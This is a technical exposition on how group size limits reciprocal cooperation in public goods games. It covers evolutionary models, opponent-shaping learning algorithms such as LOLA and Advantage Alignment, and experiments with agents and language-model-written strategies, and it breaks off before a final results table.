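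Players who all use the strictest threshold earn r − 1 each per round, which is worth (r − 1)/(1 − δ) over the whole interaction. A defector among them gets r(n − 1)/n once and nothing afterwards, so contributing is better if δ is greater than (n − r)/(r(n − 1)). With r = 1.5, this limit is 0.33 for two players, 0.63 for ten and 0.66 for a hundred, and it stays below 1/r, or 0.67, however large the group. A hundred players therefore have enough reason to contribute if they expect to meet for three rounds, compared with almost two hundred rounds under the proportional rule. The strict rule deters defection well because one defection ends all later gains, but this also means that one mistake is enough to end cooperation.

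A large group of strict reciprocators could sustain cooperation. But Schonmann and Boyd (2016) point out in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* that this doesn't explain why anyone cooperates. Rewards and punishments that depend on past behaviour can stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that harms everybody. Large-scale cooperation based on reciprocity also seems to be very rare among other primates, so our ancestors probably started without it. An explanation therefore has to show that reciprocators can increase when they are rare in a population of defectors.

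Reciprocators can't spread when they are rare and groups form at random. A rare reciprocator is grouped only with defectors. It contributes once, gets back less than it gave, sees that nobody else contributed, and defects from then on. The defectors in its group each receive a share of its contribution and contribute nothing, so they end up with a higher payoff.

Even when the strategy is fairly common, its users gain from later rounds only if all of their co-players use it too. If a share p of the population uses it, the chance of this in a group of n is pⁿ⁻¹. When nine in ten people use it, this chance is 90% in a pair, 39% in a group of ten, and 0.003% in a group of a hundred.

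That gives a tipping point, a share of the population above which users earn more than defectors. A user does worse than a defector by 1 − r/n in the first round, whatever the rest of the group does. It makes up for this only in an all-user group, where it earns r − 1 in each later round. With δ = 0.9, a player expects nine later rounds on average, and the tipping points are as follows:

| Players | Share of users needed if r stays at 1.5 | Share of users needed if r/n stays at 0.75 |
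|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 83% | 55% |
| 100 | 98% | 92% |

Unlike the patience limit, the tipping point rises steeply in both columns. With a fixed marginal return, an all-user group of a hundred is very profitable, earning each member 74 a round, but such groups hardly ever form until almost everybody is a user. This obstacle is separate from Olson's, because it remains even when each player's share of the benefit doesn't shrink.

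A more tolerant strategy can spread from a smaller share of the population, but it can't take over completely. In the five-player game with r = 2 and δ = 0.9, users who require all four co-players to contribute do better than defectors once they make up 51% of the population, and then spread to everyone. If they require only three, 37% is enough, but their share stops rising at about 75%. At that point, nearly a third of defectors are in a group with four users who keep contributing, so those defectors can free-ride in every round. The population settles at this mixture, in which over a third of groups have too few users to keep cooperating.

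### Replies that vary by degree

Much of Boyd and Richerson's pessimism might come from their use of thresholds, which are all-or-nothing rules. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* (Takezawa and Price, 2010) studdies continuous reciprocity, in which a player can contribute any amount. In the abstract of a talk with the same title, Takezawa calls the 1988 argument "premature". He reports that if players adjust their contributions to the average of the others' contributions, reciprocity evolves from a much wider range of starting populations, even in randomly formed groups of more than a hundred.

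Proportional tit-for-tat closely resembles such a rule. In a linear game, contributing with probability 3/4 has the same average effect as contributing three quarters of the full amount. The tipping points of proportional tit-for-tat can therefore show roughly how much difference a graded reply makes.

With the marginal return held at 0.75 and δ at 0.9, users of the proportional rule do better than defectors once they make up 25% of the population in groups of ten, and 28% in groups of a hundred. Under the strict rule, they need to make up 55% and 92%. The proportional rule does better because a few defectors no longer end cooperation at once. In a group of a hundred with eighty users, cooperation ends after the first round under the strict rule, but falls by about a fifth each round under the proportional rule. All the users benefit in the meantime, and each slows the decline a little, which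 helps itself as well as the others.

With r held at 1.5, the proportional rule does worse than the strict one. At the same patience, its users never do as well as defectors in groups of ten or a hundred, however common the rule is. Even when everyone else follows it, the rule is worthwhile only if patience is at least 0.94 in groups of ten or 0.995 in groups of a hundred. In the linear game, then, replies that vary by degree remove much of the effect of group size only if the marginal return doesn't fall as groups grow.

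One of the 1988 results still holds with graded replies. A lone user of the proportional rule among defectors contributes once, sees no contributions and stops, as a lone user of a threshold does. Graded replies lower the share of users that a population needs, but something else has to bring the population up to that share.

### Reciprocators who meet each other more often

Reciprocity can get started among relatives. If members of a group are related, a rare reciprocator is more likely than chance to have other reciprocators as co-players, because they may have inherited the strategy from the same ancestor. Biologists call this assortment and measure it by relatedness, which for a rare strategy is the expected share of a user's co-players who also use it.

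In pairs, a little relatedness is enough for tit-for-tat to spread if the interaction lasts long enough. With r = 1.5 and a relatedness of 0.1, a rare tit-for-tat player has a one-in-ten chance of meeting another. The player loses a little on average in the first round but earns 0.5 in each later round if the partner also plays tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if pairs can expect at least 3.5 rounds after the first.

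Boyd and Richerson extended this reasoning to groups by assuming that each co-player of a rare user is also a user with a fixed probability, independently of the others. Boyd and Schonmann (2019), in *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions*, describe this as Boyd's attempt to get around a difficulty. Relatedness fully determines whom a player is likely to meet in a two-player game, but in larger groups it determines only the average number of users. A threshold strategy depends on how often that number is high enough, and two populations with the same average can have very different chances of reaching the threshold.

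Under the independence assumption, a relatedness of 0.1 gives a user in a group of ten a one-in-a-billion chance that all nine co-players are users. But real relatives share a group because their families stayed there, so if one of a user's group-mates has inherited the strategy, the others are more likely to have inherited it too. Most groups then contain no other users and a few contain many. Boyd and Schonmann conclude that the 1988 assumption underestimates, "sometimes badly", how likely reciprocity is to spread.

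Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, derived the probabilities for small bands whose members come at random from larger populations that exchange few migrants. At the same relatedness of 0.1, their formula gives a chance of about 1 in 49,000 that all nine co-players are users. The table shows what each assumption implies for the strictest threshold when r is 1.5.

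| Players | Later rounds needed if co-players are users independently | Later rounds needed if users cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 11,600 | about 830 |
| 10 | about 1.4 billion | about 70,000 |

The middle column shows why Henrich and Boyd took a cut-off of around ten from the 1988 model. Clustering reduces the number of rounds required for ten players by a factor of about 20,000, but 70,000 rounds is still far more than any group of ten could manage. Clustering therefore makes little practical difference for the strictest threshold.

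Clustering helps much more when users have a more tolerant threshold. Suppose users keep contributing if at least a third of their co-players do, and relatedness is again 0.1. In groups of ten, a rare user reaches this threshold 5% of the time if co-players are independent and 10% of the time if users cluster. In groups of a hundred, the chances are about one in four billion and 3%. With independent draws, the share of users in a large group is almost always close to the average, which is only a tenth, so it has practically no chance of reaching a third. With clustering, the share still varies from group to group even when the groups are large.

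### A rule for when reciprocity can spread

Schonmann and Boyd used this second distribution to calculate how many interactions a threshold strategy needs to spread when rare in large groups. Suppose θ is the share of the group that has to contribute for users of the strategy to keep contributing, and R is relatedness. When users are rare, the chance P that a user's group reaches the threshold is about (1 − θ) raised to the power 1/R − 1.

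A player using the strategy gains in every interaction if its group reaches the threshold, but otherwise loses its first contribution and then stops contributing. The strategy can therefore spread if the gain per interaction, multiplied by the number of interactions and by P, the probability of reaching the threshold, is greater than the loss multiplied by 1 − P. If the gain and the loss are equal, the number of interactions must exceed (1 − P)/P, the odds against reaching the threshold.

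Those odds are extremely sensitive to the threshold. At a relatedness of 0.07, they are 18 to 1 for a threshold of 20% of the group, 45 to 1 for 25%, 887 to 1 for 40%, and about 10,000 to 1 for 50%. They are almost as sensitive to relatedness. For a threshold of 10%, they are 174 to 1 at a relatedness of 0.02 and 12 to 1 at 0.04.

The number of players doesn't appear in the rule, so with a threshold of 20%, a group of a thousand faces the same odds as a group of two hundred. This is the largest departure from the 1988 result, and it holds as long as users care about the share of contributors and not about a fixed number of non-contributors.

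Schonmann and Boyd derived the rule as an approximation for large groups and low relatedness, and compared it with simulations of 100,000 groups of about 80 to 200 individuals. The rule underestimated the number of interactions the strategy needed in eight of ten cases, at worst predicting 31 when the simulation required 43. It is still accurate enough to distinguish a threshold that needs dozens of interactions from one that needs thousands.

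Users of the rule must also profit when they keep contributing at the threshold, which in the linear public goods game requires θ to be greater than 1/r. A threshold of 10% is therefore useless unless r is above 10. With r at 1.5, at least two thirds of the group have to contribute before contributors gain anything, and at a relatedness of 0.1 the odds against having that many users in the group are almost 20,000 to 1. If the marginal return stays at 0.75 instead, r is 75 in a group of a hundred, and two contributors are enough to make a profit. Group size can therefore still matter through the payoffs, even though it doesn't affect the chance of meeting fellow users.

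Competition between neighbours can also cancel the benefit. In the model, successful groups spread their strategy by growing and sending out migrants. If local crowding limits growth much more strongly than migration relieves it, the contributors' descendants mostly compete with one another and with the defectors in their own group. In the public goods game, those defectors earn more than the contributors, so the contributors' strategy then can't spread, no matter how often the group interacts.

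### What the revised model implies for human groups

The hunter–gatherer study by Boyd and colleagues reaches more cautious conclusions about group size than the general rule seems to suggest. They modelled bands of 10 to 50 people within ethnolinguistic groups, which are populations of several hundred to a few thousand who share a language and other cultural markers. In one comparison, the strategy required about a quarter of the band to contribute. In bands of ten, it could spread with a modest number of interactions unless relatedness was too low. In bands of forty, it needed a very large number of interactions at low relatedness and a reasonable number at higher relatedness. If contributions gave the group only twice what the contributors gave up, no number of interactions was enough, because a quarter of the band couldn't come out ahead by contributing.

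Size matters here because, in their formula, a user counts towards its own threshold, which helps more in a small band. To reach a quarter of the band, a user needs two fellow users in a band of ten and nine in a band of forty. At a relatedness of 0.1, the chance of having enough is 24% in the smaller band and 13% in the larger, a moderate disadvantage for the larger band. At a relatedness of 0.02, the chances are about 2% and 0.04%, an almost sixtyfold difference. The general rule leaves out this advantage because it treats one member's share of the group as negligible.

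The answer therefore depends on how closely related people in such societies were, which is disputed. Boyd and colleagues found that tolerant strategies could spread at the higher levels of relatedness that Samuel Bowles estimated in 2006, but not at the lower levels that Langergraber and colleagues estimated in 2011. They called their results a best case because they had assumed that competition within groups was weak enough for successful groups to grow.

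Even under the favourable estimates, tolerant strategies that can spread when rare settle at a point where a minority of contributors supports a majority of defectors. Schonmann and Boyd compare this to American public radio, which a small fraction of listeners pays for. They contrast it with warfare among the Turkana, who have no formal coercive institutions, yet nearly all the men take part. A strategy that demands such high participation could hardly have spread from rarity at realistic levels of relatedness. Schonmann and Boyd think it more likely that the Turkana punish individual men who stay away, since a few people willing to punish can make it worthwhile for everyone else to contribute.

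## How group size enters the learning signal of an agent

In Boyd and Richerson's model, a strategy spreads if its users earn more than defectors. Many learning algorithms make a similar comparison within a single agent's experience. The agent varies its behaviour slightly, sees which variations bring more reward, and shifts towards those. Reciprocity can lead such an agent to cooperate only if the other players' replies noticeably affect the rewards it compares.

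### Nothing to shape in a single round

Suppose a player contributes with some probability and adjusts that probability as it learns. In one round of the linear public goods game, the gradient of its expected payoff with respect to this probability is rc/n − c, its share of its own multiplied contribution minus the cost. A naive learner raises the probability if the gradient is positive and lowers it if the gradient is negative. In the group of five, the gradient is −0.6.

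By the definition of the linear game, the other players' choices affect how much the learner earns, but not how much more it would earn by contributing. Their choices therefore don't appear in the gradient, and nobody can shape a learner in a single round. Ben will learn to withhold at the same rate whether Ann contributes always, never or at random.

For Ann to have influence, the game has to be repeated and her later moves have to depend on Ben's earlier ones. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), each agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma learned five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. This let them reciprocate, but pairs of naive learners still mostly learned to defect.

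### The shaping term for n players

The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, LOLA, adds a term to the agent's gradient. A LOLA agent predicts how its co-players will change their policies in their next learning step, assuming that they are naive learners, and takes into account how its own policy affects that step. Foerster and colleagues wrote the rule for two players and noted that the same derivation works for any number. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, wrote out the version for n players. In terms of rewards, the shaping term for player i is:

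η Σ (∂Vᵢ/∂θⱼ) × ∂/∂θᵢ(∂Vⱼ/∂θⱼ), summed over all co-players j

Here V is a player's expected total reward, θ is an adjustable setting of its policy, and η is the co-players' learning rate. The first factor is how much player i gains when co-player j changes its policy. The second factor, which is what influence means here, is how much player i's policy changes co-player j's gradient. The second factor is zero in a single round of the linear game.

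To see the effect of group size in a simple case, suppose each co-player contributes with a probability that it adjusts only slowly. The shaper contributes with a probability equal to s times the share of co-players who contributed last round, so it never contributes when s is 0 and plays proportional tit-for-tat when s is 1. The table applies the formula to a shaper that starts at s = 0, using average payoffs in an endless game. These results follow from the formula but are not published.

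| Part of the shaping term | If r is fixed | If r/n is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper's gain when one co-player contributes more | falls as 1/n | unchanged |
| Effect of s on one co-player's gradient | falls as 1/(n(n − 1)) | falls as 1/(n − 1) |
| Number of co-players in the sum | rises as n − 1 | rises as n − 1 |
| Whole term | falls as 1/n² | unchanged |

If the shaper could reply to one chosen co-player and ignore the rest, its effect on that co-player's gradient would fall only as 1/n if r is held fixed, and wouldn't fall at all if the marginal return is held fixed.

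The last row is misleading about how much the shaper can achieve. With a marginal return of 0.75, the shaping term is as large in a group of fifty as in a pair, because in the larger group it sums 49 small effects. In the pair, a full proportional reply raises the co-player's gradient from −0.25 to 0.5, so the co-player learns to contribute. In the group of fifty, the same reply raises each co-player's gradient only to about −0.235, so all 49 still learn to withhold, but 6% more slowly.

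A more recent shaping rule, Advantage Alignment, also sums over all co-players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. An action's advantage to a player is how much better that player can expect to do if the action is taken than it would on average. The rule makes an agent more likely to choose actions that benefit its co-players if earlier rounds went better than expected for the agent.

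This rule's record of earlier rounds contains only the agent's own advantages, so it is the same for every co-player. If Ben helped Ann last round and Carla harmed her, the rule gives both the same weight when Ann considers whom her next action will benefit. In a game with a common pool, the game prevents a contributor from replying to players separately, but this learning rule combines co-players even when the environment allows separate replies.

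### What one conditional player can sustain

The calculation for fifty players suggests a limit to what one player can do among naive learners who don't reciprocate. This limit follows from the payoffs alone, although none of the works cited here states it in this form.

Contributing costs a co-player c(1 − r/n) a round. The lone conditional player can contribute or withhold, which makes a difference of rc/n to the co-player. No reply, however well designed, can be worth more than that per round. It covers the cost only if:

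rc/n ≥ c(1 − r/n), or n ≤ 2r

To reach this limit, the conditional player's whole contribution has to depend on that one co-player's action. Under proportional tit-for-tat, each co-player controls only 1/(n − 1) of that contribution, so the requirement becomes r/(n(n − 1)) ≥ 1 − r/n, which simplifies to r ≥ n − 1. The table gives the amounts for r = 2 and c = 1.

| Players | Net cost of contributing | Value of the whole reply | Value of one co-player's part of a proportional reply |
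|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

So when r is 2, a lone player can sustain a co-player's cooperation in groups of up to four if the whole reply depends on that co-player, and in groups of up to three if the reply is proportional. A pair isn't a dilemma at this value of r, because each player gets back all of what they contribute. At both upper limits the co-player only breaks even, and since the reply arrives a round later, even slight impatience makes withholding better. If the whole reply depends on the co-player, who has patience δ, the limit becomes n ≤ r(1 + δ). This rules out a group of four for any δ below 1 and allows a group of three only if δ is at least 0.5.

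These limits apply to a co-player that contributes in every round. A lone player can still get occasional contributions in larger groups if it offers to contribute every round in return. In the group of five, a reply worth 0.4 a round could make up for a co-player's contribution in at most two rounds out of three. In a group of fifty with r still at 2, the limit would be one round in 24.

If the marginal return is fixed at 0.75, contributing costs 0.25 and a whole reply is worth 0.75, so a whole reply covers the cost in a group of any size. A proportional reply from one player covers it only in groups of up to four. Each player using the proportional rule returns 1/(n − 1) of an extra contribution, so the replies add up to a whole contribution only when all the others use the rule. A lone player using it therefore has less influence in a larger group, even if the marginal return stays the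 same.

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) extends opponent shaping to groups of three to five. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, and each cooperating co-player adds 2 to a player's reward, whatever the size of the group. These are the payoffs of a public goods game with a contribution of 3 and a marginal return of 2/3, so the shrinking share that Olson described is absent. If co-players cooperate in proportion to the share of others who do, their combined reply to one player's cooperation is worth 2 to that player, twice the cost of cooperating, in every group size. Each co-player's part of that reply is worth 1 in a group of three, equal to the cost, and only 0.5 in a group of five.

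### One reply among everyone else's changes

The learners so far have known their gradients exactly, but in practice they usually have to estimate them from the rewards they receive, which also depend on what the other agents were trying at the time. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of learner in groups that share a single reward, one that evaluates the joint action of all the agents and one that evaluates only its own action. It proves that the extra variance in the first learner's gradient estimates can grow in proportion to the number of other agents. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) describes the variance in a group of n agents as roughly one part from the agent's own exploration plus n − 1 equal parts from the others. As the group grows, a learner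 then needs more data per update to keep its estimates equally accurate.

In the public goods game, which is a social dilemma rather than a shared-reward task, the effects of a player's own choice and of the co-players' choices on that player's payoff both depend on the marginal return, r/n. If every co-player contributes at random half the time, their choices add (n − 1)(r/n)²/4 to the variance of the player's payoff when c is 1. This variance grows in proportion to n − 1 if the marginal return is fixed, as in the shared-reward result, but shrinks as the group grows if r is fixed, because each co-player's choice then has a smaller effect on the payoff.

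But the value of a reply also falls as the group grows, and the reply becomes much harder for a learner to detect. Suppose one player uses proportional tit-for-tat while the others, including the learner, contribute at random half the time. The learner compares its payoffs in rounds after it contributed with those in rounds after it withheld, allowing for its current move. The reply produces an average difference of (r/n)/(n − 1). The learner needs roughly 4(n − 1)³ rounds for that difference to be twice its standard error, which is about 250 rounds in a group of five, 2,900 in a group of ten and 470,000 in a group of fifty. These figures are a rough calculation from the definitions, and they do not depend on r because the marginal return scales the reply and the noise equally.

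If the learner can see the conditional player's own moves, and not just the total, it needs fewer rounds, about 4(n − 1)², or 9,600 in the group of fifty. If the conditional player responded only to this learner, about 190 rounds would be enough, even if the learner couldn't see who contributed.

Algorithms can also filter out some of the noise. An existing method called COMA compares an agent's action with the alternatives while holding the other agents' actions fixed. Kuba and colleagues show that, with this method, their bound on the extra variance no longer depends on the number of agents. However, their proof assumes the agent already has exact values for every combination of actions. An agent that has to learn those values from experience still has to detect the faint effect of the reply in its data.

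The same noise can hide the gain from defecting. *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning* studies agents that learn the value of each action under a fixed marginal return. It reports that cooperation rises with group size and then levels off at about 50%, and attributes this to the gain from defecting being small relative to the full range of payoffs. With a marginal return of 0.2 and fifty players, defecting gains 0.8 a round while payoffs vary over a range of 9.8. An agent that can't tell the values of the two actions apart chooses almost at random, so the resulting cooperation isn't evidence of reciprocity.

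These calculations also assume that the other players keep the same policies while the learner collects its data. In Souly and colleagues' training set-up, all the naive co-players update their policies after every episode of 100 rounds. A learner that needed 470,000 rounds would therefore have to combine data from 4,700 successive versions of each co-player.

A shaper faces the corresponding problem when it tries to judge its own effect. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, found that a shaper in their two-player games needs to remember what happened within an episode, so that it can reward or punish, and what happened in earlier episodes, so that it can see how the co-player's policy is changing. In a two-player game the co-player has only the shaper to adapt to, but in a larger group each co-player is adapting to everyone else, so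 a rise in contributions after the shaper changes its behaviour may have nothing to do with the shaper.

LOLA partly avoids this problem by calculating each co-player's next step instead of inferring its influence from past rewards. But the calculation assumes that co-players are naive learners. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction, points out that this makes LOLA inconsistent when the co-player is any other kind of learner. Letcher and colleagues illustrate the problem with two riders who face opposite ways on a tandem. The riders should nearly cancel each other's force, but each would prefer to pedal forwards. Naive learners settle where their forces add up to 1. Two LOLA riders each push harder because they expect the other to give way. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle at a total of 1.33, where both are worse off than naive learners.

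Applying the n-player formula to the same game with more riders makes the error larger. Naive learners would still settle at a total of 1, but three LOLA riders settle at 3, and with four the total never settles. Each rider expects every other rider to give way, so the mistaken predictions add up as the group grows. With a smaller learning rate, the total would fail to settle only in larger groups. This extension isn't in the paper.

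### Learning from a start in defection

To learn that cooperation is rewarded, an agent must sometimes cooperate and then receive the reward. Suppose a group of five has one conditional player, which uses proportional tit-for-tat, and four co-players that mostly defect but each contribute by chance in one round out of ten. The conditional player reciprocates a lone contribution a quarter of the time, so each co-player's contributions draw a reply in about one round out of forty.

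If the conditional player contributes only after all four co-players have contributed, this condition is met once in 10,000 rounds. In a group of ten, it is met once in a billion. A lone player therefore faces a problem with either a proportional reply or a strict rule. Learners encounter a proportional reply often enough, but in most groups it is worth too little to change what they learn. A strict rule makes each co-player's contribution decisive when all the others contribute, but learners that start from defection almost never reach that situation.

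The rarity of the rewarding event depends on how many cooperators it requires and how often players cooperate, as well as on group size. In another of their games, Souly and colleagues required three cooperators for the best outcome in groups of both four and five. They calculated that players choosing at random would reach it 31% of the time in the group of four and 50% of the time in the group of five, because the larger group has more potential cooperators. If each player cooperates only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.4% and 0.9%, so the larger group is still more likely to reach the outcome, but both groups do so far less often.

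When the number of players who have to coordinate grows with the group, the chance of a useful learning step can fall quickly. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game in which each agent chooses between two actions. In this game, the probability that a single sample moves learning in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents, even though the variance of the gradient estimates also falls. A signal that is nearly always zero varies very little, so low variance does not guarantee that an agent is learning.

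Remembering individuals also leaves a learner with less experience of each situation. An agent with a separate response to every combination of moves needs five probabilities in the two-player game, 33 in a group of five and 1,025 in a group of ten. If it remembers only its own move and the number of co-players who contributed, it needs 11 in a group of five and 21 in a group of ten. Counting makes the policy much easier to learn, but the agent then can't tell which co-player it should respond to.

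*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which covers two-player games between language models, reports that co-players that start out defecting need a longer period of incentives to cooperate before a shaper can exploit them. In the linear public goods game, a shaper can't provide that incentive by contributing regardless of what the learners do, because a benefit they receive either way doesn't change their gradients. It has to contribute in response to their contributions, which are rare at this stage.

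Random variation can sometimes get learners past this stage. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* examines pairs of learners and finds that a stable cooperative outcome isn't enough, because the learners also have to reach policies from which learning leads to that outcome. The paper concludes that noise in the learning process is critical for reaching them. Reaching these policies resembles passing the tipping point for strict reciprocators in an evolving population, except that here the learners have to change their own policies. Both learners in a pair have to drift towards cooperation at about the same time, and in a larger group that needs most of its members to cooperate, many more have to do so.

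## Experiments with learning agents and language models in groups of different size

The first experiments on opponent shaping used two agents. In 2023, Souly and colleagues ran the first direct test in larger groups, placing one shaper among two, three or four naive learners. They compared the group's total earnings with those of a group made up only of naive learners, and the shaper's earnings with those of its co-players.

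### One shaper among naive learners

Souly and colleagues tested two kinds of shaper. LOLA, described above, predicts each co-player's next learning step. The other, SHAPER, is a neural network with a memory that learns from experience which behaviour influences its co-players. It plays 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds with the same co-players, who update their policies after every episode while SHAPER's policy stays fixed. An evolutionary search then keeps the versions of SHAPER that earned most over all 1,000 episodes and tries variations on them. A version that changes its co-players' habits early can therefore benefit for hundreds of episodes.

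The shapers played four games, and adding players changes each game differently.

| Game | Payoffs | What changes between three players and five |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, and each cooperating co-player adds 2 | One player's cooperation adds 7 to the group's total instead of 3 |
| Snowdrift | Those who shovel split a fixed cost, and everyone benefits if at least one player shovels | More players can leave the work to someone else |
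| Tragedy of the commons | Cooperating costs 3, and everyone gets 5 if enough players cooperate | The number needed is two of three, three of four and three of five |
| Stag hunt | Hunting costs 3, and if at least half the group hunts, each hunter adds 6 to a catch that everyone shares | A hunter's share of what it adds falls from 2 to 1.2 |

Only the prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma in the sense used here. In the other games a player can gain by cooperating, for example by shoveling when nobody else will. The stag hunt includes Olson's shrinking share, so each hunter also gains less from the smallest successful hunt in a larger group. By the payoff formula, two hunters in a group of three gain 1 each, and three hunters in a group of five gain 0.6 each. In a group of four, two hunters only break even.

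Souly and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different random starting points. SHAPER produced higher total earnings than LOLA in most games. But the advantage of both over naive learning shrank as groups grew, and Souly and colleagues report that with more players neither method found better outcomes than naive learners did. In groups of three, SHAPER exploited its co-players in all four games, that is, it earned more than they did. In groups of four and five its success varied, and it had the most trouble in the commons game and the stag hunt, where cooperation is rewarded only if a majority cooperates.

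The prisoner's dilemma is the most informative of the four because a shrinking share can't explain a decline there. Two of the effects calculated in the previous section could. If the shaper replies in proportion to how many others cooperated, its reply is just enough to make up for what a co-player loses by cooperating in a group of three, and too small in the larger groups.

The reply is also harder to detect in a larger group. By the same rough estimate as before, a learner needs about 32 rounds to notice a proportional reply in a group of three, 108 in a group of four and 256 in a group of five. The naive learners updated their policies every 100 rounds, so a single episode gave them enough evidence in a group of three but much too little in a group of five. Both calculations predict a decline within the narrow range of sizes that Souly and colleagues tested, but neither establishes what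 happened, because SHAPER could have found some other way of replying.

The way they measured welfare may also exaggerate the decline. They rescaled total earnings to compare games and group sizes. In the prisoner's dilemma, total earnings rise linearly with the number of cooperators. Suppose the scale runs from everybody defecting to everybody cooperating, and a shaper that itself defects always gets exactly one co-player to cooperate. The welfare score would then be 33% in a group of three, 25% in a group of four and 20% in a group of five, even though the shaper had changed one player's behaviour each time.

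In the commons game, adding players doesn't make cooperation steadily harder. Players choosing at random meet the target 50% of the time in a group of three, 31% in a group of four and 50% in a group of five. The pattern is similar for a shaper that tries to free-ride. It needs both co-players to cooperate in a group of three, all three in a group of four, but only three of the four in a group of five. If the co-players chose at random, it could free-ride 25%, 13% and 31% of the time, respectively. Comparing groups of four and five in this game therefore mixes the effect of an extra player with the effect of a more lenient target.

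### Adding more shapers

If a lone player has too little influence, adding more players who can influence others, called shapers, might help. Souly and colleagues also tested this and found that the effect depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, total earnings were highest when about a third of the players were shapers, or one in a group of three. When shapers were in the majority, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that total earnings fell.

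This looks at odds with the earlier calculations because shapers behave differently from the conditional players in them. Those players followed a rule of reciprocity, and their combined replies made cooperation more rewarding. A shaper keeps whatever behaviour earns it the most, so a second shaper adds influence but is also another player that will exploit others if that earns it more.

In snowdrift, where one shoveller is enough, more shapers raised total earnings because they helped settle which naive learner would shovel. In the commons game and the stag hunt, two shapers in a group of three coordinated. One cooperated along with the naive learner, and the other defected, as the group needed only two cooperators. Coordination failed when there were more players or more shapers.

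The conditions favoured coordination, because the shapers in each group evolved together, never met shapers from another group, and so adapted to their particular partners. Shapers trained separately would presumably find it even harder to coordinate.

### Groups in which every agent uses the same method

Later work has used groups of more than five to study a different question. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced the Advantage Alignment rule described in the previous section in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, and tested it in a simulated orchard with seven agents. An agent earns 1 for every apple it eats, and apples grow back only if there are other apples nearby, so agents that pick a bush bare destroy it for everyone.

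Five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two agents that exploited it. The copies scored 1.63 on average, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a standard self-interested learner scores 1. The best of the other methods scored 0.94. The researchers followed the protocol of an earlier contest and scored only the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would score lower.

The result shows that a shaping method can remain competitive in a group of seven, including against two exploiters. However, the five copies shared one neural network, so an update that made one of them more restrained did the same to the other four. A lone shaper has to change the behaviour of co-players that learn separately. Duque and colleagues also used seven agents throughout.

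In their later simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, Duque and colleagues did vary the number of agents, from two (one company and one investor) to ten, while keeping the initial capital the same. Groups using the shaping rule reached about the same total wealth at every size beyond the smallest. But here too, all the companies shared one policy and all the investors shared another. The experiment shows that the method still works when more agents adopt it together, which is easier than influencing agents that haven't adopted it.

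The comparison group in that experiment consisted of ordinary learners that each received the sum of everybody's rewards, so no agent had any reason to free-ride. They still failed to find the best policies once there were more than two companies and two investors. Duque and colleagues suspect that the learners could no longer tell which agent's action had raised or lowered the total. This fits the earlier result that the noise in a shared reward grows with the number of agents. Larger groups of learners may therefore seem less cooperative partly because their members have more trouble learning, which would happen even if nobody's interests conflicted.

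Researchers have also begun to train language models to shape each other. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* covers games with one shaper and one naive learner, both based on a small model from Google. In its prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 and the naive learner 0.10. Total earnings doubled, but the naive learner was worse off than under mutual defection. A shaper can therefore raise a group's total without benefiting the players who cooperate with it. This matters when interpreting welfare scores such as those of Souly and colleagues. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies Advantage Alignment to language models in the prisoner's dilemma and in negotiation games, and states the rule for an agent with a single opponent.

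### Strategies that language models write as programs

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared much larger groups. Asking a language model for a decision in every round would be expensive with hundreds of players, so they asked each model for complete strategies in advance. The model described a strategy in words, then turned it into a program. Half the prompts asked for a strategy with a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half asked for a selfish one. Three small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote a total of 9,216 programs for three 20-round games.

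The programs were given only the number of co-players who had cooperated in earlier rounds, not which ones, so they had the same information as a player using proportional tit-for-tat or a threshold. Many of them resemble those rules. The GPT model's most typical collective program for the public goods game is a threshold strategy that contributes if at least half the group did so in the previous round. Claude's most typical one also contributes if at least half of its co-players did, but below that it contributes with a probability that falls in steps and never goes under 25%.

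In one test, Willis and colleagues formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 programs, with each group written by a single model, and varied the share of programs with a collective rather than a selfish attitude. In the public goods game, earnings collapsed for programs by Claude and GPT when the collective share dropped to around 40%, while Gemini's programs kept contributing even in entirely selfish groups. Group size had clearer effects in the other two games. In one, where players harvest a shared resource that regrows, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 they achieved only half of the possible gain even when all were collective.

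### Imitation in groups of 4 and 64

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude. In every generation the users play four games in randomly formed groups. Each then looks at one other user and may copy that user's model and attitude, with a higher probability the more the other user earned. A user who switches receives a new program of the chosen type. After 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, the outcomes were these:

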